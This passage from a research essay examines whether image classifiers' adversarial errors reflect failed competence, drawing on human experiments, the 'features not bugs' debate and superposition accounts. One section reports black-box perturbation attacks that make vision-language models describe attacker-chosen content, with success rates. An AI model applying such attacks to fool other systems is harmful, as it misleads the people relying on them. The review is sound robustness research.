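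In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argues that people's mistakes in the 2018 experiment are less surprising once visible changes are allowed, since an attacker could keep increasing the change until people made mistakes. Borji also objects that the effect was small and that other distortions, such as blur, might explain it. The untimed experiments, published a year later, partly answer the objections about visibility and distortion, but not the one about size, because the human effect at ε = 2 is tiny.

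Some people compare adversarial examples to visual illusions, which fool everyone. Borji replies that it takes skill to make an illusion, while a single step along the gradient can turn many photographs into adversarial examples. Illusions also exploit many different brain functions, such as perceiving motion or grouping shapes. A few drawings that fool people are therefore poor evidence that people have a weakness like GoogLeNet's.

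### Whether people have adversarial examples of their own

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that there are no known adversarial examples for human vision. They use the definition that engineers apply to machines, which requires that an attacker can take any picture the observer recognises and, with a tiny change, make the observer give it any wrong label the attacker chooses. Hard pictures, ambiguous ones such as the duck-rabbit, and visual illusions do not qualify, because each depends on a special kind of picture.

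Wichmann and Geirhos give the example of a photograph of bananas. Changing it by at most 1 per cent of the brightness range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, makes a standard network classify the bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. They conjecture that no change of this size will make people see a crocodile. They grant that the answer is strictly unknown, and say they would be proved wrong if people chose "crocodile" over "banana" when looking straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

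The 2018 experiment falls well short of this. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, its participants were right only about 75 per cent of the time on unaltered pictures, where guessing would give 50. They had to choose between similar things, such as cabbage and broccoli, and the pictures were large enough to extend into the blurry edges of their vision. These choices are sensible for detecting a small effect, but they reveal little about how people recognise objects in ordinary conditions. The untimed experiments used small enough changes, but they showed a slight preference between two pictures rather than a mistake about what either contained.

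In August 2023, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* reported a much larger effect on humans. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used robust classifiers to perturb pictures, then showed them to people for 200 milliseconds with nine labels to choose from. About 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the perturbations were designed to produce a particular wrong label, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, against a chance rate of 11 per cent. Equally large perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect. The disruption was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing does not explain it.

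These changes were a good deal larger than the one in the banana example. Gaziv and colleagues limited the straight-line distance between the old picture and the new one to 30, with each of the 150,528 colour values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that comes to

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

per value, or about 20 levels out of 255. This is nearly eight times the limit that Wichmann and Geirhos set. Random changes of the same size leave human recognition intact, which makes the result striking, but it does not refute their conjecture.

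It is also unclear whether Gaziv's participants made a mistake. If someone repaints a photograph of a dog until it shows a cat's face, "cat" may be the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking what people would say with no time limit. Their participants' wrong answers counted as errors because people gave the correct label when they looked longer. In Gaziv's experiment, looking longer made little difference, which suggests that many of the pictures had come to resemble something else. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raises the same problem for tests of machines, reporting that images from common attacks often fool people too. The label that researchers use to mark a classifier wrong may therefore no longer be the one people would give.

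All this evidence may make people look less vulnerable than they are, because an attacker can usually calculate how a network's answer will respond to each pixel, but nobody can do this for a person. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, four robust classifiers judged computer-generated pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree. The four matched people's choices 65 to 72 per cent of the time on pictures aimed at other classifiers, but only about half the time, as expected by chance, on pictures aimed at themselves. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system may have its own weak spots, hidden because researchers cannot easily target an individual.

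This possibility keeps the banana conjecture open, but it cannot explain all of the difference between people and machines. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time.

### Why poor human eyesight does not excuse the network

If the input argument is right about the panda, whose two versions are identical as ordinary image files, then people never faced the change, so they are not evidence for the sceptic's second premise. A system with the concept had seemed unlikely to make this error because people do not make it, but now the chance that it would is unknown.

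That only partly helps GoogLeNet's defender. Suppose two students are taking an exam while someone outside blows a dog whistle. The student who can't hear it passes, and the one with unusually sharp hearing fails. The first student's hearing explains why the whistle didn't disturb her, but it doesn't show whether the second student knew the material and lost concentration or had never learned it.

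A performance constraint excuses a failure only if it acts on the system that failed. Blurred vision limits people, but GoogLeNet was the system that failed, and it had the more detailed view. The altered picture still contained the black eye patches and round ears by which people recognise a panda. GoogLeNet's answer would be wrong even if people made the same error. As Elsayed and colleagues point out, people in a hurry are probably bad at telling whether a number is prime, and a machine that copied their answers would still be wrong.

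The defender can reply that the extra detail is the obstacle, because it interferes with a recognition process that would otherwise succeed. Researchers can test this by removing the detail. Firestone cites work in which networks resisted perturbations better after researchers gave them a human-like fovea, the sharp centre of the retina, or a layer that imitates the first stage of the visual cortex, which is some evidence for interference. But the networks of Elsayed and colleagues also saw blurred pictures, and the perturbations fooled every network. This is partly because the researchers kept only pictures that fooled all ten, though they did find such pictures. Blur removes perturbations that depend on fine detail, but an attacker who knows about the blur can make coarser ones.

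People can see those coarser perturbations and, given time, usually still name the object correctly, while the networks give the attacker's answer. The sceptic can therefore point to people who have the concept, receive the disturbance and are still right. The limits of the human eye no longer explain the difference, so a defender of the network has to find a constraint in the network or its task that excuses the error.

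## Differences in the answers humans and machines may give

Humans and machines may describe the same image differently because the machine must choose from a fixed list of answers. AlexNet must divide all of its confidence among 1,000 labels, none of which means "television static" or "none of these". A person looking at the fooling image that AlexNet labels "crossword puzzle" can describe black, white and grey bars on a swirling background. Firestone argues that a network could process the picture much as a person does and still give a strange answer, because it can only pick the label that fits best.

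This output argument has an advantage over the argument from poor eyesight because the constraint it describes acts on the system that failed. It also allows a harmless reading of the network's confidence, as a measure only of how far one label leads the others on the list. A person who had to choose between "crossword puzzle", "school bus", "bagel" and "starfish" might be just as confident that the first was the best option, and still be sure that the picture showed no crossword.

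In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and nobody confuses a rubber duck with a live duck. An ImageNet classifier can give only one kind of answer in both cases. If this restriction causes the strange labels that classifiers give adversarial images, people under the same restriction should choose the same labels.

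### People with the network's labels

Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online for each of seven experiments and 400 for an eighth. In most of the experiments, participants learned that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and had to guess those answers.

The first experiment used 48 images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. People saw each image above two labels, AlexNet's and one chosen at random from the other 47. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers excluded incomplete and hasty responses, and 98 per cent of the remaining 185 people beat chance. People tended to prefer the random label for only three images.

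A random label can be easy to rule out, as when colour alone makes an orange-yellow blob look more like a bagel than a pinwheel. In the second experiment, participants therefore chose between AlexNet's first and second labels ("bagel" and "pretzel" for the blob), and 91 per cent still tended to favour the first. Another group chose from all 48 labels, and 88 per cent of these participants matched AlexNet more often than chance. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63 per cent of the pictures, compared with about 10 per cent by chance. The results hardly changed when the researchers simply asked "What is this?", so the agreement did not depend on people's theories about machines.

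The other four experiments used fooling images that look like static, perturbed digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. In each experiment, more than 80 per cent of participants beat chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify such images, and that people and machines rely, or can rely, on some of the same features.

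### What "88 per cent" measures

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They point out that 88 per cent is the share of people who matched AlexNet's labels more often than chance, not the share of pictures on which people and AlexNet agreed. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so someone who matched AlexNet on two pictures counted as agreeing with it, despite disagreeing on the other 46. Mean agreement was about 10 per cent, or 4.9 pictures out of 48. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched AlexNet on 24 or more.

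The table sets the two measures side by side. The numbers of people are those left after exclusions.

| Pictures and task | People | People above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the machine's label from 48 | 161 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
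| Fooling images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static: match one of eight pictures to a label | 167 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits: pick a digit other than the original | 164 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise: two labels | 195 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures: two labels | 368 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

To show how generous the original measure is, Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would score on the 48-label task. Each guess has a 1 in 48 chance of matching the network, so the probability of exactly $k$ matches is

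$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives 36.4 per cent for no matches and 37.2 per cent for exactly one, which leaves 26.4 per cent for two or more. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches and half of those with exactly one, since one match is just what chance predicts. The blindfolded group would score

$$26.4 + \frac{37.2}{2} = 45.0 \text{ per cent}$$

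The right baseline for 88 per cent is therefore 45 per cent. The gap is still large, and Dujmović and colleagues accept the measure as a reasonable test of whether agreement exceeds chance. However, it is a poor measure of how much people agree.

The drop in mean agreement from 74 per cent with two labels to 10 per cent with 48 looks like a collapse, but most of it may come from the number of rivals. Suppose that each label seems to fit a picture to some degree, that these degrees of fit vary along a bell curve, and that a person picks the label with the best fit. If the network's label fits better than the others by $d$ standard deviations on average, it wins against $m-1$ rivals with probability

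$$P_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(x) the share of it below x. An advantage of $d$ = 0.92 produces 74 per cent agreement with two labels, and the same advantage produces about 12 per cent with 48. This is close to the observed 10 per cent. People's answers in both tasks are thus roughly what one would expect if the network's label had a modest advantage in resemblance over a random one.

 

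The calculation treats all the pictures alike, but agreement varied widely between them. It was high for the picture AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence", which looks like one, and lower, though still above chance, for pictures such as the "computer keyboard", which contains repeated rectangles. For 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. The most popular human answer differed from AlexNet's for three quarters of the pictures, and AlexNet's label ranked ninth in popularity on average. Dujmović and colleagues infer that people used colours and simple shapes to rule out some labels and then guessed among the rest.

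### Rival labels, and pictures that fool ten networks

If people were choosing by ruling labels out, their agreement with the network should fall when every label fits the picture's visible features. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 pictures and 200 new participants. Half of the participants chose between the network's label and three others that also fit those features, and the other half chose between the network's label and three random ones. For example, AlexNet labels one picture containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all involve such a curve. Agreement was 49.8 per cent with the random labels and 28.5 per cent with the competing ones, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

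The researchers chose the competing labels by their own judgement, and plausible alternatives will reduce agreement on any picture that shows nothing definite. They reply that the network had the same alternatives among its 1,000 labels and still assigned its choice more than 99 per cent confidence. That comparison is also uneven, because Nguyen and colleagues evolved the pictures to raise the network's confidence, not people's.

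Such pictures may exploit the quirks of a single network, in which case people's disagreement would mean little. Another experiment therefore used 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. With random alternatives, people again agreed with the networks more often than chance. With competing labels, which the researchers based on descriptions by 20 other people, agreement fell slightly but significantly below chance. People also agreed with one another more than with the networks. One of the researchers had first removed any pictures that actually depicted the labelled object. That is sensible in a study of adversarial images, but it excludes the cases in which people and networks would agree most.

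This result is some evidence against Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance to the network's label if the pattern is visible, fools several systems, and is aimed at a system that recognises ordinary images as well as people do. The 20 pictures meet the first two conditions but do not clearly meet the third, since the ten networks included AlexNet, which gets only about 57 per cent of ImageNet photographs right.

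Agreement also depended heavily on which fooling image people saw. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several for each label. In one test, Dujmović and colleagues used images that the network was equally confident about. Agreement was well above chance for the images that people had rated most like the labelled object, and below chance for those rated least like it. Agreement was close to chance on fooling images for handwritten digits, and no image in a new set of static-like pictures produced agreement significantly above chance.

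People and networks respond to some of the same colours, curves and repeated patterns, but they do not sort the pictures into the same categories. An orange curve leaves a person undecided between a volcano and a table lamp, but it is enough for the network to single out "volcano". This is evidence that people and networks see differently, but it does not settle whether the network has the concept of a volcano. The restricted list of labels explains why the network names some object, but not why one label scores so much higher than the others.

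### A network that can decline to answer

Giving the network another possible answer tests the output argument more directly. Bendale and Boult (2015) did this in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, four years before Zhou and Firestone's experiments and without retraining AlexNet. They observed that a real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for great white sharks and other large fish. Each label therefore has a typical pattern across all 1,000 scores. Their method, OpenMax, measures how far a new picture's pattern is from the typical patterns for the leading labels, and shifts some of the score to "unknown" if the distance is large. Fooling images often stand out because they raise one score without raising the related ones.

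Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ordinary photographs, 15,000 photographs of things not on AlexNet's list and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 9,847 more pictures correctly than plain AlexNet, and 3,450 more than a version that declined to answer whenever its confidence was low. AlexNet's scores thus contained information that many of these pictures were abnormal, but the usual final step prevented that information from affecting the answer. This supports the output argument better than the human experiments do, although OpenMax also adds a comparison that AlexNet does not make.

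The option to decline gives less protection against an attacker who plans for it. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) added OpenMax to GoogLeNet, the network that mislabelled the panda. This system correctly labelled two fooling images and two pictures of random noise "unknown". They then perturbed these four pictures and eight photographs towards each of the other labels. Perturbations of the usual kind reached the chosen label in 65 to 91 per cent of attempts, depending on the picture. Perturbations designed to take account of OpenMax's typical patterns reached it in 95 to 100 per cent.

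### When "panda" is on the list

Limits on the answers a network can give explain much less of GoogLeNet's error on the altered panda. Its list of labels includes "panda", which it chose for the original photograph, so having to pick the best label from the list did not force it to answer "gibbon".

Zhou and Firestone's experiments with perturbed images do not close this gap, because participants could not choose the right answer. In the digit experiment, people had to name a digit other than the one they saw, and they matched the network 16 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. In the experiment with noise patches, a person looking at a subway train might have to choose between the network's answer, "milk can", and another wrong label. Such tasks can show that a perturbation resembles something, but the network made its mistake with the correct label available. Zhou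 and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda even under forced choice. They attribute this to the limits of human eyesight, which cannot account for GoogLeNet's mistake.

The requirement to give a *single* label might still matter. Firestone notes that one person might call Michelangelo's *David* "man" and another "marble" without seeing it differently, and he suggests comparing ranked lists of answers. Such lists could show that people and networks agree more than their single labels suggest about a teapot with the texture of a golf ball, since both labels describe something in the picture. They help less with the panda that a network labelled "gibbon", because people can see nothing in that picture that the label describes. The network's confidence in "gibbon" was 99.3 per cent, which left at most 0.7 per cent for "panda", even if it came second.

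### Models that answer in their own words

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in ordinary language, provide a further test of whether a fixed list of answers causes the errors on perturbed images. They can name anything, describe a picture as noise or reply that they cannot tell, so they should largely avoid these errors if the list is the cause.

*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) cites an earlier finding that imperceptible noise in the background of a picture can change a model's answers about it.

 

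The same review also describes pictures, made to fool one model, that led other models to specific wrong answers.

Far newer systems are still vulnerable. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that models would describe different content, chosen in advance. They had no access to the inner workings of the commercial models they tested. The altered pictures misled GPT-6 Astra 60 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 61 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 97 per cent. No colour value changed by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps. People in the untimed experiments still named objects with few errors at the same limit.

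These percentages need some care, because a language model judged whether each description carried the meaning of the chosen target, and the main test used only 100 pairs of pictures. On a stricter measure, which required a description to match every keyword people had assigned to the target, the rates were 20, 16 and 48 per cent. With a limit of 4 steps, the attacks had little effect on the two GPT models. Even so, these models sometimes named the wrong thing without having to choose an answer from a list. Zhao and colleagues also tested o3, an older model that can reason about pictures before it answers. It sometimes noticed suspicious marks in a picture and still described the attacker's target.

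Giving a model the option to decline does not necessarily remove the pressure to answer. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested seven openly available models with "unknown" as an explicit option. Under heavy noise, two of them chose it about 80 per cent of the time, a third model chose it 16 per cent of the time, and the other four almost never did. With no picture at all, six of the seven never chose it. All seven are small models, well behind the leading ones.

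*Know What You do Not Know* (2025) includes one case in which a model stopped answering and another in which it gave a confident wrong answer. As a picture became noisier, GPT-4V first answered correctly, then became confused, and finally described coloured, pixelated noise instead of answering. AlexNet could not give this sort of reply to television static. Claude identified a bridge in Kyoto with 90 per cent confidence, but when the picture was heavily blurred, it placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy with 75 per cent confidence.

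Someone defending the model's competence could treat its trained habit of always answering as another performance constraint. That might explain why a model guesses when it sees too little, but not why a perturbed photograph makes it give the particular wrong answer an attacker chose when the right one is still available.

Some evidence suggests that a system can give a wrong answer while retaining the information needed for the right one. *PDA* (2026) describes a defence that rephrases a question in several ways, splits each version into smaller questions and combines the replies. Without this defence, models shown perturbed pictures gave wrong answers to simple questions, such as what type of soup was in a bowl or whether a scene was in daylight. With it, in the examples that *PDA* presents, some phrasings still produced errors, but most of the replies supported the correct answer. These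 examples are selected successes, and the extra questions may help for reasons other than drawing out information the model had retained. If the pattern is general, though, the perturbation does not erase the information needed for the right answer, and the error comes from how the network uses it.

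## Whether a network's errors and successes have the same cause

If a perturbed photograph still contains what a model needs for the right answer, the fault lies in how the model gets from the picture to the answer. By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, the error still counts against the model's competence if the parts of the model that produced it also explain its successes. The faint pattern added to the panda photograph may have disrupted the process by which GoogLeNet recognises pandas and gibbons. Or it may have supplied the kind of evidence that process normally uses, so that the network labelled the picture "gibbon" for the same reason it labels real gibbons "gibbon".

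### Training a network on another network's mistakes

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a way to test whether a network's errors and successes have the same cause. If the perturbations that make a network label images "cat" contain patterns that real cats also have, a new network should be able to learn to recognise real cats from the perturbations alone.

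In their framework a *feature* is any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Take a task with two labels, coded as $y$ = +1 and $y$ = −1. A feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that the mean of $y f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

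$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the label, but an attacker can reverse its agreement with the label. Suppose that furriness agrees with the label by 0.9 on average and an attacker can lower this by at most 0.1, leaving at least 0.8. If a faint texture agrees by only 0.2 and the attacker can lower this by 0.5, its agreement falls to −0.3 and it points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards both features for being useful, regardless of how easily an attacker could reverse them.

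The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels, and went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Take each training photograph, say of a dog, pick a wrong label, say "cat", and perturb the photograph slightly until the network labels it "cat".
3. File the perturbed dog under "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks completely mislabelled.
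4. Train a new network from scratch on this set and nothing else.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels in two ways. In the first, they picked them at random. The new network then labelled 63.3 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network with normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In the second, they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". This is a much harsher test, because the visible shape of a dog then always goes with the label "cat" in training, and a network that learned from visible shapes would get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The new network labelled 43.7 per cent correctly. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad labels, the two methods gave 87.9 and 64.4 per cent, against 96.6 per cent for normal training.

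So the perturbations towards "cat" share something with real photographs of cats. The first network must respond to it, or the perturbations would not have changed its answers. It seems to mistake a dog for a cat by using some of the same patterns that help it recognise cats, which counts against the performance reading. Similarly, a birdwatcher who identifies gulls by the colour of their legs will misname one whose legs somebody has painted. His mistake comes from the method he uses to identify ordinary gulls correctly, not from distraction.

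The result also explains why an image perturbed to fool one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set. This would be expected if some designs pick up the same fragile patterns more readily than others.

The experiment does not show how much an ordinary network relies on these patterns when visible ones are also available. A network might combine a sound way of recognising cats with a fragile one.

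### Replies and later tests

In August 2019 *Distill* published a set of comments on this work, several with new experiments. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain weak traces of robust features. He trained a simple classifier on the random-label set using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5 per cent on ordinary photographs. At least some of the 63.3 per cent may therefore come from robust features. On the fixed-rule set the same method reached only 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the lower of Ilyas's two figures, which comes from that set, is the better evidence.

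Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the perturbations were not necessary. He trained a network only until it got 63 per cent of test photographs right, then collected the 18,768 training photographs that it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these unaltered photographs, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7 per cent on the test set. In a variant, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained only on the clothing pictures and those labels classified 91 per cent of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about what the first network has learned, and that the experiment with perturbed images is one case of this.

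In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept most of this but deny that it undermines their claim. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a field "frog", and a second network trained on that mistake can learn that green goes with frogs. The second network has then learned a feature that works on ordinary pictures, as they originally claimed. Wallace's result further weakens the case for defending the network, because no attacker arranged those 18,768 mistakes, and they too seem to come from cues that often give the right answer.

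*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) was the most damaging reply. Nakkiran looked for perturbations that would fool one network and no others. At each step, his method changed the picture to push the target network towards the wrong label and ten other networks towards the right one. These perturbations fooled the target about 99 per cent of the time. They fooled a freshly trained network into the same answer only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, whereas standard perturbations did so 52 or 82 per cent of the time, depending on how he limited the change. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his own perturbations, the new network learned almost nothing about the true labels.

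| What the new network trained on | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Photographs with correct labels (Ilyas and colleagues) | 95.3% |
| Perturbed towards a random label (Ilyas and colleagues) | 63.3% |
| Perturbed by a fixed rule (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% |
| Unaltered photographs that another network mislabelled (Wallace) | 49.7% |
| Fixed rule, standard perturbations (Nakkiran) | 23.7% and 33.2% |
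| Fixed rule, perturbations that fool one network only (Nakkiran) | 2.5% and 2.8% |

The experiments used different networks and different limits on the perturbation, so small differences between rows mean little. Nakkiran's pairs of figures are for two ways of measuring the size of a perturbation. Under one of them, even with the standard perturbations, the new network's answers matched the visible object (40.4 per cent) more often than the hidden pattern (23.7 per cent). The result in the last row may also have another explanation. Nakkiran's method pushes the picture towards its original label for ten networks, so it may strengthen the fragile patterns of the original object, and a network that learned to attach the wrong label to those patterns would score close to zero. But if the pictures contained much that was typical of the target label, other networks should have responded to it,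 and they did not.

Nakkiran also built a toy case with no fragile patterns in the data. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight noise, and one label in ten is wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a classifier for this task could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9 per cent of its examples, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data. This fits the performance reading well, because the network first learned to tell black from white and then became fragile by memorising wrong labels, which did not help it classify new pictures. The effect closely resembles the interference from memorised answers in clock arithmetic.

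Adversarial examples therefore do not all have the same cause, and Engstrom and colleagues say that they never meant to claim otherwise. They hold that some adversarial examples would survive even if engineers removed every defect of this kind. Buckner writes that the critics replicated and largely extended the original findings. That describes Goh's and Wallace's work fairly but understates Nakkiran's result, which showed that one can fool a network without changing any pattern that another network could learn from. The image that GoogLeNet misclassified as a gibbon was made with a standard gradient method, and such methods tend to produce perturbations that also fool other networks and contain patterns those networks can learn from. The error therefore probably depends partly on patterns that help GoogLeNet classify real photographs, though nobody has established this for that particular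 picture.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, pointed out that Ilyas and colleagues had trained networks only with labels. They prepared one set of pictures that kept only robust features and another that kept only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each set in four ways: using labels, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They then tested how accurately a simple readout could identify the objects from each network's internal activity. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, the robust features kept 79 per cent of the accuracy that complete pictures gave, and the non-robust features kept 31 per cent.

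Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that happen to suit training with labels. That may be right, and it matters for whether such features carry information about pandas, but it does not show that GoogLeNet's errors are failures of performance rather than competence. GoogLeNet was trained with labels, so if it learned these shortcuts, they are part of how it succeeds.

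### Too many features for the space

A different account puts the fault in how networks store features. A layer with $d$ units can represent $d$ features without any overlap, by giving each its own direction at right angles to the rest. It can represent many more if the directions overlap a little, and the overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. This packing is called *superposition*. If $h$ is the activity of the layer, $a_i$ the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction (of length 1), then reading off feature $j$ gives

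$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is what the network ought to read. The sum is interference from everything else in the picture.

In a layer with two units and four labels, the first unit might hold the evidence for "panda" minus the evidence for "teapot", and the second the evidence for "gibbon" minus the evidence for "bagel". A photograph with 0.5 of panda evidence, 0.4 of gibbon evidence and no evidence for the other labels sets the units to 0.5 and 0.4, so the network outputs "panda". If an attacker adds 0.2 of teapot evidence, the first unit drops to 0.3 and the output becomes "gibbon", although the picture still contains more evidence of a panda than of anything else and the attacker has added nothing gibbon-like. In a large layer, the overlaps between features are smaller but more numerous. If the gibbon direction overlaps by 0.05 with each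 of 200 unrelated features, raising each of those features by 0.05 raises the reading for "gibbon" by 0.5.

If GoogLeNet's error came about like this, the performance reading would be much more plausible, because the teapot evidence plays no part in recognising gibbons and disturbs the answer from outside that process. Such cases fall under what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference. They cite work by Zhong and colleagues in which a fully trained network contained several procedures for the same kind of sum, so that a cruder one could spoil the results of a better one.

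The packing can constrain the network's performance even though it also helps the network succeed by letting it represent so many things. Human memory is similar, since people need it to understand any sentence, yet its limits count as a constraint on performance when clauses nest too deeply. We excuse the reader's mistake because the same knowledge gives her the right answer once she has a pencil. For a network, the equivalent of the pencil would be extra units, with everything else it has learned left unchanged.

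### How far interference explains the errors

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on small networks whose features they knew exactly. Each network had to compress its input into fewer units than there were classes, then identify the class with the most evidence. Because the task is simple arithmetic, the researchers could recompute the right answer after every perturbation and distinguish a network's mistake from a change in the correct class.

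The researchers calculated from the overlaps which perturbation should work best. The perturbations found by a standard attack pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. Networks with as many units as classes gave each class its own direction, and all 1,000 attempts to fool them failed. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not alter that class's inputs.

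This is strong evidence that interference *can* make a network fragile, though Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient. The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks built on self-attention, with a narrow layer just before the labels. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that turned a truck into a "car" also pushed the classification towards "ship" and away from "horse", as the overlaps predicted. With two units in the narrow layer for the ten labels, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten units it was 0.16, so the overlaps accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation. But the two-unit network, where the overlaps predicted the side effects better, labelled only 59 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the ten-unit network.

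Networks trained without a narrow layer can also end up using only a few dimensions if training penalises large weights heavily. Under the heaviest penalty, the activity occupied about six dimensions and the correlation was 0.79, while under the lightest it occupied 29 and the correlation was 0.14. All these figures concern the last step before the labels. There may be more interference in earlier layers, whose features nobody has listed. GoogLeNet's last hidden layer has 1,024 units for 1,000 labels, so the labels do not have to overlap there. ResNet-18, a later network, has only 512 units in that layer for the same number of labels, so some of them must overlap.

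Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that interference between features stored in the same units might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their small networks had to store 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to fool, although this vulnerability dipped temporarily when features settled into opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attack made them store fewer features.

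Researchers have no way to turn superposition up or down in a real network such as ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis compared ordinary and robust versions of it and estimated their superposition indirectly. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to describe a layer's activity with a few features at a time from a long list. It described the robust versions more accurately, which suggests that they have less superposition. This shows that robustness and low superposition occur together in ResNet18, and perhaps that robust training produces low superposition, but not that superposition makes the ordinary version fragile.

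Gorton and Lewis also counted active features. If attacks work by interference, perturbed pictures should activate many features at once. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary pictures activated 126 features on average, and pictures perturbed in many small steps activated 351. That fits the prediction, although an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures might need more features to describe unfamiliar activity. Pictures perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon, activated 128 on average. They activated more features than ordinary pictures in the early layers, but the difference had almost vanished by the last stage.

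The two accounts are harder to tell apart than their titles suggest, because both explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, networks trained on data with strong correlations arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. When the data had no correlations, the arrangements differed and 5 per cent transferred. Transfer therefore does not prove that a perturbation contains real features of the target object.

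The relabelling experiment is more of a problem for the interference explanation. Suppose an attacker makes a network classify pandas as gibbons by adding teapot features, and a new network trains on those images with the label "gibbon". The new network will learn to associate teapot features with gibbons, which won't help it recognise real gibbons and will make it misclassify real teapots. For it to do well on ordinary photographs, as Ilyas's did, the interfering features must also appear in real examples of the target class. Gorton and Lewis propose that they do, arguing that attacks contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in their own right, but they did not test this explanation.

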